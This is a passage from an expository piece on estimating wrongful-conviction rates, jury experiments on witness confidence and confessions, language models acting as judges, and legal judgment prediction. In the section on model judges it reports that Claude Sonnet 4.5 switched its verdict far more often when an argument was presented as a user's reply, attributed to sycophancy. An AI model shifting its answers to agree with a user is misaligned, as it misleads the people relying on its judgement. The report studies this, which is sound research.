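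The official review is still under way. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Virginia Crime Commission to Review Eight Executions* counts more than 7,000 cases linked to Burton. By July 2025, the department had flagged over 1,100 for review, according to WVTF's *Forensic Science Board gets update on Burton DNA cases* (2025). In September 2026, the state's crime commission appointed a panel to examine more than 300, according to WMRA's *Virginia State Crime Commission appoints panel to review Mary Jane Burton cases* (2026).

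Burton's typing errors could make the 11.6% too high for Virginia as a whole. They don't directly change the estimate, which relies on new DNA tests of the samples she kept, but if they helped to convict innocent people, her files would contain more false convictions than a careful analyst's. Random assignment of cases doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the cases similar only when they reach the analysts, and the analyst's work then affects the verdict.

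Jenkins counts 13 people cleared through the state's testing project. Burton had done some of the analysis in at least nine of these cases, and registries list false or misleading forensic evidence as a factor in three of the 13. Forensic errors therefore don't seem to explain most of these false convictions, although the registries' coding may be incomplete. Several other employees also kept swabs, so researchers could compare the error rates in their cases and Burton's.

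Tampering with the physical samples would be more serious, because a modern test could wrongly exclude a guilty man if Burton had switched or contaminated a swab. WVTF reports that Kramer's research suggests Burton might have tampered with evidence, but the errors Jenkins describes are in testing and reporting, not switched samples. The 11.6% therefore still stands as an estimate for these files, though there is more doubt than in 2017 about whether it applies to other laboratories.

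Even a DNA exclusion doesn't guarantee an exoneration. The 13 people cleared are fewer than half the number of convictions Walsh and colleagues thought the DNA called into question. Some of the others may be guilty, and Jenkins warns in a presentation that "Eliminated does not mean exonerated". But for some, the evidence or effort needed to clear them may be missing.

### An estimate from death row

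Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because these receive so much scrutiny that most of the errors might come to light. Almost all follow a jury trial, courts review them repeatedly, and prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004. Of these, 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of 2004. That percentage understates the errors, partly because many prisoners had arrived on death row recently, and exoneration there takes about ten years on average. Another 35.8% had left death row, usually for life imprisonment, and the intense search for mistakes largely stops once execution is no longer possible. Gross and colleagues found that prisoners no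 longer facing execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those still facing it.

They dealt with both problems through survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use when patients leave a study before its end. The idea is to calculate the chance of exoneration in each period among the people still on death row, and then combine the periods. Suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death. In the first ten years, 20 are exonerated, and at the end of that time 480 others move to life sentences, leaving 500. In the next ten years, ten of those 500 are exonerated. A simple count gives 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. But the chance was 2% in each decade, so if everyone else had stayed on death row, the total would have been

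1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96%

Gross and colleagues estimated that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all remained under threat of execution indefinitely. That is about 307 of the 7,482 people in their data, compared with the 117 exonerations they counted.

"Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death" calls 4.1% a conservative estimate of false convictions among people sentenced to death, because some innocent people would never be cleared, however long the search continued. The estimate assumes that prisoners who left death row would have been exonerated as often as those who stayed, had they stayed too. The true figure is higher if judges tend to reduce sentences when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, but it could be lower if they mostly reduce them for clearly guilty people whose sentencing hearings were unfair. A few exonerated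 people may also be guilty, which would make the estimate too high.

### Asking prisoners

Neither method covers ordinary crimes such as burglary and drug dealing. Loeffler and colleagues tried to include them by asking prisoners directly. For five months from November 2015, they gave an anonymous questionnaire to every man entering Pennsylvania's prisons through its main reception centre. Of 2,846 men, 2,678 answered at least part of it.

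About 70% of the men said their latest conviction was right. The other 30% called it wrongful, but many of them had a narrower complaint, such as an unfair trial or one charge too many. Only 8.2% of all the men said they had done none of the things they were convicted of.

Some of those men were presumably lying. To estimate how many, the researchers looked at answers about earlier convictions, because a man with five previous convictions is very unlikely to have been innocent every time. Of the 165 men with five previous convictions, five said that none of their convictions was correct. Even if each man had a 30% chance of rejecting any given conviction, the expected number of such answers would be less than one.

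The full model allowed the chance of accepting a conviction to vary between men. In the best fit, 56% accepted every conviction, 42% accepted each one about 70% of the time, and 2% rejected them all. Loeffler and colleagues treated the 2% as implausible and subtracted it from 8.2%, leaving 6.2%. The correction is imprecise, with a range of 0.1% to 3.2%. It also removes only men who always claim innocence, so a man who admits his old burglaries but lies about his latest one still counts as innocent.

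For this reason, they describe about 6% as an upper bound. False claims of innocence are probably the larger source of error, but the survey can also miss innocent people. Someone who bought a harmless powder believing it was cocaine, as may have happened in some of the Harris County cases, would probably report that he had committed the offence.

The figure also varies widely by crime. It was about 40% for rape, but fewer than 50 men in the survey reported a rape conviction. Loeffler and colleagues assume that many of these cases involved disputes about consent. When asked a broader question about which offences they had committed, 9% of the men convicted of robbery said none.

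### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Convictions covered | What counts as an error | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | Sexual assaults, including some murders, in Virginia, 1973–1987 | DNA excludes the convicted person and the file offers no good alternative explanation | 11.6% |
| Gross and colleagues | Death sentences in the United States, 1973–2004 | An exoneration, including those projected if the threat of execution had continued | At least 4.1% |
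| Loeffler and colleagues | All crimes leading to prison, for men entering Pennsylvania's system in 2015–2016 | A plausible claim of complete innocence | 6.2% |

These figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of convictions and define error differently. Before DNA testing, courts had no reliable way to correct a rape victim who picked out the wrong man. Capital cases receive far more attention before and after the verdict. The Pennsylvania survey includes drink-driving, where mistakes about who committed the offence are presumably rare.

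The Virginia retest is the best evidence that ordinary-looking convictions can include many unnoticed errors, since the researchers didn't select cases by claims of innocence. The death-row study gives the most reliable minimum error rate, but only for capital cases. Only the survey covers common felonies, and it depends on prisoners' honesty. None of the three checked robbery convictions like Cole's against independent evidence, so a figure within Gross's range of 1% to 5% would be an informed guess.

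All three also estimate the share of convictions that are false, which differs from the false-acceptance rate, f, the share of innocent defendants who are convicted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 convictions are false. Then f is 50% if the same courts acquitted 50 other innocent defendants, and 10% if they acquitted 450. The formulas for correcting a model's predictions use f, so a researcher can't insert 4.1% or 11.6% into them directly.

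### Unexonerated convictions in training data

A conviction that has not been overturned may still be wrong. In 2006, Justice Antonin Scalia of the U.S. Supreme Court endorsed an error rate of 0.027% for American convictions, calculated by dividing known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by all felony convictions. Gross and colleagues call the claim "silly" because it assumes that courts had found every error, including errors in burglary and car theft cases that nobody had re-examined.

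A developer who corrects only the exonerated cases in a training file assumes that the other convictions are correct. If 400 of 10,000 convictions are false and ten have led to exonerations, correcting those ten labels leaves 390 errors. The remaining labels are unchecked, and the lack of an exoneration does little to confirm them. This is especially true of recent convictions, because even a successful challenge usually takes years. In the Virginia data, by contrast, DNA independently supports 186 convictions, at least on the question of who was involved.

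Training a model to find false convictions by using exonerations as the label creates a further problem. If all exonerated people are innocent, then for convictions with record x,

chance of exoneration = chance of innocence × chance that someone detects it

Suppose 4% of murder convictions with surviving DNA evidence are false and reviewers find a quarter of those errors, so the exoneration rate is 1%. Suppose also that 8% of robbery convictions without DNA evidence are false and reviewers find one in a hundred of those errors, so the exoneration rate is 0.08%. A model that predicts exonerations perfectly would rate the murder convictions as more than 12 times as doubtful as the robbery convictions, although the robbery convictions are twice as likely to be false.

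## Experiments that keep the facts fixed and change the presentation

In 1993, a federal jury convicted Shaun Deckinga, a Minnesota carpenter, of two bank robberies. Three tellers had identified him in court and said they were positive or sure. Jurors later told a newspaper that they convicted him because the tellers seemed so certain, according to an account reprinted in *Mistaken identification* (Cutler and Penrod, 1995). The real robber, Jerome Clepper, confessed within weeks of the trial. He had put foil over a front tooth in one robbery to make it stand out, and one teller had recognised Deckinga partly by a tooth.

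The jurors may be right about what convinced them, but we can't confirm this from the case because there was other evidence. Acquaintances had also said that the man in the bank photographs looked like Deckinga, and a witness had contradicted his alibi. Testing whether the tellers' certainty made the difference would require rerunning the trial with the same tellers sounding less sure. Psychologists do something close to this with mock trials.

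### What a changed verdict can show

Suppose researchers give 400 people the file of Cole's case, including a film of his confession. A coin toss decides whether each person sees a version that shows only Cole or one that also shows the detective. In the first group 70% convict, and in the second 50% do. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and both judge the same confession, so the facts of the case can't explain the difference of 20 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between groups of this size, so the gap measures how much the camera angle sways people's verdicts.

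In psychologists' experiments with staged confessions, viewers who see only the suspect tend to judge the confession more voluntary than viewers who see the suspect and the interrogator equally. The bias remained when the experiment used a longer confession based on a real case.

The design doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. If Cole is guilty, the camera angle that produced more convictions also produced more correct ones. Some experiments also vary more than presentation. Adding a confession to a file adds evidence, and a witness's certainty may be evidence too, so the experiments differ in how well they isolate persuadability.

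### How jurors judge a confident witness

In a 1979 experiment, Gary Wells, Rod Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson staged a theft in front of students, who then tried to pick out the thief from photographs. Because they had staged the theft, the researchers knew which witnesses had chosen correctly. They questioned some of the witnesses as a lawyer would, and other students, acting as jurors, decided whether to believe them.

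The jurors believed about 80% of the witnesses who had picked the right person and about 80% of those who had not. If T is 1 for a correct identification, then s and f were both about 0.8, so the jurors' decisions contained almost no information about T. A witness's apparent confidence accounted for 50% of the variation in whether jurors believed them. A 1984 review by Wells and Murray found that confidence accounted for less than 10% of the variation in accuracy.

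In 1981, Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel varied how well the witnesses could see the thief:

| View of the thief | Witnesses who were right | Witnesses whom jurors believed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 33% | 62% |
| Moderate | 50% | 66% |
| Good | 74% | 77% |

The jurors took the viewing conditions into account, but not nearly enough. Witnesses' accuracy rose by 41 points from the worst view to the best, while jurors' belief in them rose by only 15. In good conditions the jurors' trust was about right, so the experiment doesn't show that people always believe witnesses too readily.

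Confidence also affected verdicts in more recent experiments. In one, 542 people read a murder trial transcript, and those whose version had a confident witness were more likely to judge the defendant guilty. How often the witness had seen the defendant before did not affect their verdicts, although a familiar face should be easier to recognise. A second experiment with 169 people had the same result.

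Relying on a witness's confidence is sometimes reasonable, however. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that adult witnesses' confidence and accuracy are strongly related when police run a fair line-up, the officer doesn't influence the choice, and the witness states their confidence immediately. Earlier research, including some by Wells, was considerably more pessimistic.

The timing of a witness's statement therefore matters. Suppose a clerk says "I think it's him" at the line-up, an officer replies that she has picked the suspect, and a year later she tells the jury she is certain. Her first statement is useful evidence about her memory. The extra certainty came from the officer's reply, which would have produced it just as easily if she had picked the wrong man. An article by Lebensfeld and Smalarz in the Wrongful Conviction Law Review (2022) reports that cross-examination fails to protect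 against the effects of such feedback.

### Confessions that jurors say they ignored

Saul Kassin and Katherine Neumann compared confessions with other evidence in 1997. Their mock jurors read summaries of four trials, for murder, rape, assault and theft. Each summary had weak circumstantial evidence, either alone or with a confession, an eyewitness identification or testimony about the defendant's character. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people were more likely to vote guilty when there was a confession, even if they read that the defendant had been incoherent when confessing and had immediately recanted. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) summarise the result as showing that confessions have more impact than eyewitness or character testimony.

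Confessions may deserve greater weight if they are more often right. Experiments are more revealing when they give jurors a reason to discount a confession and test whether they do. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, gave 85 psychology students transcripts of a murder trial. The transcripts varied in whether the police had put the defendant under heavy pressure and whether the judge admitted the confession or told the jurors to disregard it. Control groups read a trial without a confession.

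The high-pressure confession raised the conviction rate even when the students thought the police had coerced it, when the judge had struck it out, and when they said it had not influenced them. They otherwise appeared to follow the law, in that they considered this confession less voluntary, remembered the judge's ruling and reported that the confession had less influence on them.

The 85 students were spread over at least five versions, so the average group had at most 17 people. If half of such a group convicts, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points in each direction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, covering 48 experiments and 8,474 participants, supports the general finding that inadmissible evidence still affects verdicts after a judge tells jurors to ignore it. Jurors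 complied better when the judge explained why.

A juror can disobey the judge and still get the facts right. A confession given freely to an officer who forgot to read the suspect his rights might be inadmissible but true. Even a coerced confession can be weak evidence of guilt, so a juror who cares only about T might reasonably give it some weight. Whether or not the students should have given the confession weight, they described their own reasoning inaccurately. This matters for training data that includes written reasons, because an adjudicator can sincerely write that a confession played no part in a decision even though it changed the outcome.

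Palo Alto University's *The impact of variations in confession evidence on jurors’ decision-making* summarises a 2020 study by Henderson, Levett and a colleague, in which jurors gave heavy weight to consistent confessions even when the interrogation might have contaminated them. Consistency is weaker evidence if the interrogator supplied the details, as some of the exoneration records suggest can happen.

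Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* quotes research suggesting that potential jurors are now more aware of false confessions, although they still generally regard people who confess as probably guilty. The 1997 experiments may therefore overstate the effect on a jury today. A model trained on several decades of verdicts would combine the habits of earlier and more recent jurors.

### Whether professionals do better

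D. Brian Wallace and Saul Kassin tested 132 judges from three American states in 2012. The judges read a murder case in which the other evidence was strong or weak and the confession was high-pressure, low-pressure or absent. They recognised that the high-pressure confession was coerced and should not have been admitted, but when the other evidence was weak, it still made them more likely to convict. When asked to assess whether admitting the confession was a harmless error, as an appeal court would, the judges were able to set it aside. Having to answer that question separately may have helped them do so.

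In the 2005 work, Kassin and his co-authors also tested whether police investigators and students could tell true confessions from false ones. Ten prison inmates each confessed on tape, half to a crime they had committed and half to one they had not. The students were generally more accurate, while the investigators were more confident and more inclined to believe the confessions. People who only heard the recordings were more accurate than people who watched them. This last comparison is especially useful because it shows a change of presentation affecting accuracy as well as belief.

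Surveys suggest that legal training doesn't correct the common belief that confident witnesses are accurate. *What Italian Defense Attorneys Know about Factors Affecting Eyewitness Accuracy* (Magnussen, Safer and colleagues, 2013) compared answers from several groups. The correct answers, based on the views of eyewitness experts, were that confidence at trial is a poor guide to accuracy, that jurors can't tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, and that things unrelated to accuracy can change a witness's confidence.

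| Group | Confidence at trial is a poor guide | Jurors can't tell who is accurate | Unrelated factors change confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US judges | 33% | 39% | 89% |
| Norwegian judges | 31% | 40% | 85% |
| US prosecutors | 22% | 38% | 82% |
| US defence lawyers | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Italian defence lawyers | 34% | 56% | 85% |

Most judges knew that an eyewitness's confidence can change for irrelevant reasons, but only about a third concluded that confidence at trial is a poor guide to accuracy. American defence lawyers did far better. Some of their advantage may come from suspicion rather than knowledge, since students also gave more correct answers when researchers told them to be sceptical of eyewitnesses. The surveys measured beliefs, not decisions, and are more than a decade old.

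### How well mock trials represent real ones

Critics of mock-jury research point out that participants are often students, usually read a short case summary by themselves, and give verdicts that don't affect a real defendant. The use of students is probably the least serious concern. Brian Bornstein's 1999 review found few differences between students' and other adults' verdicts, and the judges in Wallace and Kassin's study responded to a coerced confession much as students had.

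The lack of deliberation is a more substantial difference, because one careful juror might correct the other eleven. But Kalven and Zeisel found that in American juries the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always won. Voting can also enlarge a bias that jurors share. Suppose a confident witness raises each juror's chance of favouring conviction from 40% to 60%, and the jurors form their first opinions independently. The chance that at least seven of the twelve favour conviction then rises from 16% to 67%.

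Short summaries may exaggerate effects because a single piece of evidence stands out more in them than it would among days of testimony in a real trial. The camera bias also appeared with a longer confession, which is some reassurance about that one finding. Nobody can fully answer the objection about consequences, since researchers can't randomly assign real defendants to confident witnesses. Real conviction rates are not a substitute for such an experiment. Kassin noticed that cases with confessions end in conviction unusually often, but, as with the file of robbery verdicts, that could reflect who confesses as well as how jurors react.

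The experiments are therefore good evidence that presentation affects verdicts, but much weaker evidence of how many real verdicts it changes. Researchers shouldn't use a value of s or f from a mock trial to correct a file of real verdicts.

### Language models as judges

Language models are easier to test than people because the same model can decide thousands of versions of a case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used them to measure how much a judge's decision depends on the advocates' skill.

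Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They reasoned that a legal question was hard if competent judges disagreed on it. Four language models acted as advocates, each writing several arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. Another model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, and named the party that should win. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 of these model judges, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, in about 24,000 trials.

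The advocates appeared on either side at random. A strong advocate was therefore as likely to have the better case as the worse one, and if the arguments made no difference, each advocate should win about half the time. For a pair of advocates that win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the judge's persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests and the other 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Suttle and Lillis also averaged p₂ over all the pairs, weighting each pair by its number of contests.

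The averages ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and about 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. The formula doesn't take into account which advocate won more, so chance alone pushes the score above zero. With about 100 contests per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average roughly 0.04. Chance could therefore account for a fair part of the lowest averages but not of the highest, and the effect was statistically significant for every judge.

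A low score can mean that a judge has formed its own view, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. To separate these possibilities, Suttle and Lillis first reran the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Between 11% and 58% of the decisions changed, depending on the judge. Eight judges consistently favoured either the first or the second position. Others had no overall preference but still changed many decisions.

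On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5-nano, a small model, changed 58% of its decisions, compared with about half for a coin toss. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11%. GPT-5-nano on that setting also had the lowest average persuadability of all the judges, but its low score evidently reflected confusion rather than independence.

In another test, the judges first decided each case without arguments, then saw a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the side they had rejected. The low-reasoning GPT-5-nano switched sides 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 switched in 17% to 19% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% to 11%, which suggests that these larger models' verdicts depended on more than the argument they were shown.

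Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its answer in 11% to 18% of cases when it saw the argument alone. It switched in 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its own earlier answer and presented the argument as a user's reply. The facts and the argument were the same, so the increase is a clear effect of presentation. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. When there is an advocate on each side, there is no single user's opinion to agree with.

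### Better points or better writing

An advocate can win by making a point that the judge had overlooked or by writing the same points more attractively. Suttle and Lillis tried to measure how much each contributed. For half of the arguments, they gave the advocates a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summaries should have narrowed the gap.

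It narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. In a more direct test, each of two advocates argued against itself, with the summary given to one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. It won 56% to 68% of the time with GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, and 51% to 59% with GPT-5.1.

Legal content therefore makes some difference. But a summary of the original arguments leaves out some of their content, such as which points a good advocate stresses and how the advocate connects them logically. So the small effect of the summary doesn't prove that the rest of the gap came from style.

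Suttle and Lillis also compared countries, on the assumption that models know more American law than Irish law. Persuadability was higher for the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference between countries was significant in only 13. They treat the result as a hint that judges respond to legal substance, because the judges respond more where they know more. But with only five cases from each country, the American cases may simply have been more evenly balanced.

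Some features of the arguments were associated with winning. All four versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, favoured the side that made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, so a weak position could explain both why they argued from purpose and why they lost.

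As a rough check, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when guessing would have produced about 90. Like the model judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, but unlike them, neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The model judges may have been responding to something the graduates considered unimportant, but the graduates agreed so little that it is hard to say whose judgement was better.

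### Separating proper from undue persuasion

A judge should be somewhat persuadable, because the point of hearing both sides is that a good argument may change the result. Suttle and Lillis note that a judge who never changes position is as bad as one who always sides with the best advocate. Their cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. The original court's decision can't be treated as the right answer, because the dissenting judges may have been right.

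Where the truth is known, the true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates can separate the two. Suppose half of the claims before a judge are true. With a weak advocate, the judge accepts half of all claims. With a strong advocate, the judge accepts 60%, but this could happen in very different ways:

| Advocate for the claim | True claims accepted, s | False claims accepted, f | All claims accepted | Correct decisions |
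|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% | 70% |
| Strong, helps only true claims | 0.90 | 0.30 | 60% | 80% |
| Strong, helps all claims equally | 0.80 | 0.40 | 60% | 70% |
| Strong, helps only false claims | 0.70 | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |

The three strong advocates would get the same score if they were measured only by how often they win. But the first makes the judge more accurate, the second has no effect on accuracy, and the third makes the judge less accurate. Persuasion that changes the judge's decisions is undue unless it makes the judge better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

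To measure this, researchers would need cases whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, like the staged thefts and the inmates' confessions. They would need both strong and weak advocates to argue for true and false claims. They would also need to vary content and style separately, for example by having one writer put the same points in plain and polished prose and a second person check that no point was added or lost. Auditors can apply the same design to a model trained on verdicts.

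Hard questions of law need a different standard, because there may be no fact for s and f to refer to. Researchers could still insert errors that everyone would recognise as such once noticed, such as a misquoted statute, and test whether a fluent advocate persuades the judge despite them. Suttle and Lillis propose comparing the models with senior lawyers and judges, whose work the models would do. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether a 70% win rate for the stronger advocate is unusual. Even with it, they consider how much influence is too much "ultimately a political question", because a more persuadable judge puts people who can't afford a good advocate at a greater disadvantage.

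## What models trained on court outcomes have learned

In legal judgment prediction, researchers train models on past cases to predict how a court will decide. The input is usually a description of the facts taken from a published judgment. For the European Court of Human Rights, the label is whether the judges found a violation of a particular right. For Chinese criminal cases, it is usually the charge, the article of law and the sentence.

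A prediction counts as accurate when it matches the court's decision, so accuracy measures agreement with the court. A prediction that differs from the decision may still be right, as in Cole's case. Researchers sometimes describe agreement with the court as correctness. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports models that matched the European Court of Human Rights' decisions about 69% of the time, and estimates that if the Court used them, over 30% of its rulings on violations would be "incorrect".

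A model can often match a court's decisions and still do little better than a simple rule. The U.S. Supreme Court mostly accepts cases that it has some reason to reverse, so always predicting that the side bringing the case will win is right nearly 68% of the time. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) lists a well-known model that was right 70% of the time when tested on about 28,000 of the Court's decisions.

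### Results hidden in the wording

Judges write their judgments after deciding the case, and may choose and phrase the facts to support the result. The wording of a record can then reveal the outcome, a problem known as leakage. France's Court of Cassation, for example, traditionally introduced an argument it was going to reject with "alors, selon le moyen, que" and one it was going to accept with "alors que". Models trained on its judgments have reached 97% to 99% accuracy, and Zambrano suspects they were detecting stylistic cues like these.

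*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leakage helps models predict outcomes. The study used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as those over unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. The models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words long. They predicted whether the worker would win, lose or get some other result, such as an order for more evidence. A language model had extracted these texts from the judgments and labelled 32,030 of the claims for training. A human expert labelled the other 1,128 for testing.

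The main model based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases, each with a weight for or against each outcome. A language model that could not see the weights or the outcomes then picked out 200 of the phrases, or 4%, as likely to reveal the result. They included "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". Watson and colleagues used this list in three tests:

| Predictor | What the test shows | Score |
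|---|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | Starting point | 62.27 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | Whether the phrases are enough to predict outcomes | 56.07 |
| Original model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test cases | Whether the model relies on the phrases | 60.85 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | Whether a model can do without them | 61.62 |
| Human experts | How well people do with the same summaries | About 51 |

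The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 100. It gives rare outcomes as much weight as common ones. With this mix of outcomes, a model that always predicted a loss would score about 22.

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the experts, yet retraining without them lowered the score by only 0.65 points. Both results are possible because the rest of the text carries much of the same information. If a summary contains "claimant failed to", other phrases in it probably also suggest a weak claim, and the retrained model can use those instead.

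Watson and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that useful information remains after the giveaway phrases are removed, but some of the remaining 4,800 phrases may also reveal the outcome. The list of 200 giveaway phrases is rough. When a law professor and a doctoral student checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%, while the language model agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Some phrases on the list may be harmless. "Unauthorised deduction from" was a strong sign of a win, but it is also an ordinary name for a type of wage claim, which a worker could use long before the decision.

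Training on documents from before the decision would be a cleaner test. In a 2021 experiment that Watson and colleagues describe, Medvedeva and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights, and performance fell. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because early documents can lack relevant facts that emerge later.

### What the tribunal scores say about truth

The comparison with human experts does not show that the models understood the disputes better. The experts were two doctoral students specialising in employment law, who were told to expect each claim to take about a minute and a half. The models had also been trained on 32,030 labelled examples from the same source, which the students had not studied.

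A model can also predict these labels better by learning about procedure. Watson and colleagues counted withdrawn and settled claims as losses, so a worker who accepted £20,000 to drop a claim gets the same label as one whom the tribunal disbelieved. A worker can also win because the employer failed to respond in time. A model can learn which kinds of claim tend to end in these ways without learning anything about how the employer behaved.

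Removing leakage makes the task closer to real prediction, because the text no longer reveals the decision. But the model still learns to predict V. If tribunals too often disbelieve workers who have no written evidence, a model trained without leakage would learn to predict that those workers lose. Masking phrases that reveal the decision would not correct this, because the workers lacked written evidence before the decision was made.

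### When the model learns the judge

Zambrano tested how much predictions improve when a model learns from a single judge's rulings. The data were 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but leaves each judge to decide how much weight to give them. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a pooled model on rulings by the others. French law makes it a crime to profile judges by name, so the study uses invented names such as Anatole and Orillon.

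The models predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. They used facts such as what each parent had requested, what the child wanted and whether either parent had a history of abuse. The best judge-specific model had a macro-F1 of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model, although the pooled model was trained on more than 14 times as many rulings.

Those two figures exaggerate the typical gain because they compare the pooled model with the best of 13 judge-specific models, each tested on only 62 to 165 rulings. In one round of tests using random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, the pooled model scored 78.7% and the judge-specific models scored between 76.2% and 87.0%. Four of the judge-specific models did worse than the pooled model. In a second round, with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, two did worse. Most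 of the judge-specific models therefore did better, but often only modestly.

Each model was also tested on different cases, so a judge with easier cases would appear more predictable. A better test is to apply one judge's model to another judge's cases, and Zambrano reports that the patterns did not transfer. Some of that failure may reflect differences between towns rather than judges. Leakage is also possible, because a language model extracted the facts from the finished judgments. One of these facts was whether the father was a fit parent, and a judge who had decided in the mother's favour might have described him less generously.

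Other research that Zambrano reviews also suggests that models learn about judges. In 2020, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling gave a model only the surnames of the judges in European Court of Human Rights cases. It predicted 65% of the outcomes correctly, while guessing would have been right about half the time. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that a judge's identity was more useful for predicting asylum decisions than the applicant's credibility or grounds for fearing persecution.

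The asylum result tells us more about truth than the custody result does. There may be no single correct answer about where a child should live, but whether an applicant faces persecution at home does not depend on which judge hears the case. Suppose two judges are randomly assigned similar cases, and one accepts 80% of claims while the other accepts 20%. Because their acceptance rates differ by 60 percentage points, their error rates must average at least 30%, whatever share of the claims is true. We could tell from the verdicts alone that many decisions were wrong, but not which ones.

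Real asylum cases do not fit this example exactly. Barale and colleagues found that vulnerable applicants were more likely to go before judges who rarely granted asylum, so the judges' caseloads differed.

Researchers can also model judges' influence on outcomes in order to remove it. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model by Williams and Kolter that separates differences between judges from differences in defendants' risk when courts set cash bail. Like a majority vote, this method can help only with errors that vary from judge to judge.

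### Learning jurors on purpose

Some researchers set out to model the adjudicator. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) found that two simple kinds of model predicted jurors' leanings from pre-trial questionnaires more accurately than the majority vote of professional jury consultants did.

In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell (2026) trained a model on people's responses to a confession. About 1,200 jury-eligible American adults read about a robbery trial with two defendants, George and William. George had confessed to the police, and participants rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely they were to find William guilty because of George's statement.

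Each participant read one of four versions of George's statement. In three, he said he had committed the robbery with "William", with "the other person" or with someone whose name was blanked out. The fourth pointed to William only when combined with William's own testimony. The versions come from U.S. Supreme Court cases about when prosecutors can use one defendant's confession at a joint trial. Courts sometimes edit a confession to hide a name, so the first three could all begin as the same statement.

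The researchers first asked existing language models to predict each participant's rating from the case and the participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. GPT-4.1 was wrong by an average of 2.52 points, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. Claude's ratings were usually too low. The participants also disagreed with one another. Their ratings differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, so a model that always predicted the correct average would have been wrong by that much.

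Harrington and Stillwell then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, by training it further on the participants' answers. They report that the model's answers to several questions became statistically consistent with the human ones, and that errors for some demographic groups fell from 40% to under 10%. But they did not set aside data for validation, so it is unclear whether the model learned how jurors react to confessions or memorised the typical ratings for four short texts. They plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and keep some of them for testing.

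George and William are fictional, so there is no truth about William's guilt for the model to learn, only what jurors find convincing. Harrington and Stillwell suggest that judges and trial lawyers could both use such a model. A judge could check whether an edited confession would still turn jurors against William, and a prosecutor could use the same predictions to find the most damaging wording the court would allow.

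### Outcomes that a decision hides

Some models for courts predict a later event instead of a verdict. In bail cases, this is often whether the defendant misses a court date. The judge's decision affects whether anyone can observe this event, so it measures T less directly than it seems to. A detained defendant nearly always appears because the jail brings him to court, so his appearance doesn't show whether he would have come on his own.

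De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain what this does to a model. A developer wants P(T = 1 | x), where T is now 1 if a defendant with record x would miss court if released. A model trained only on released defendants instead learns

P(T = 1 | x, released)

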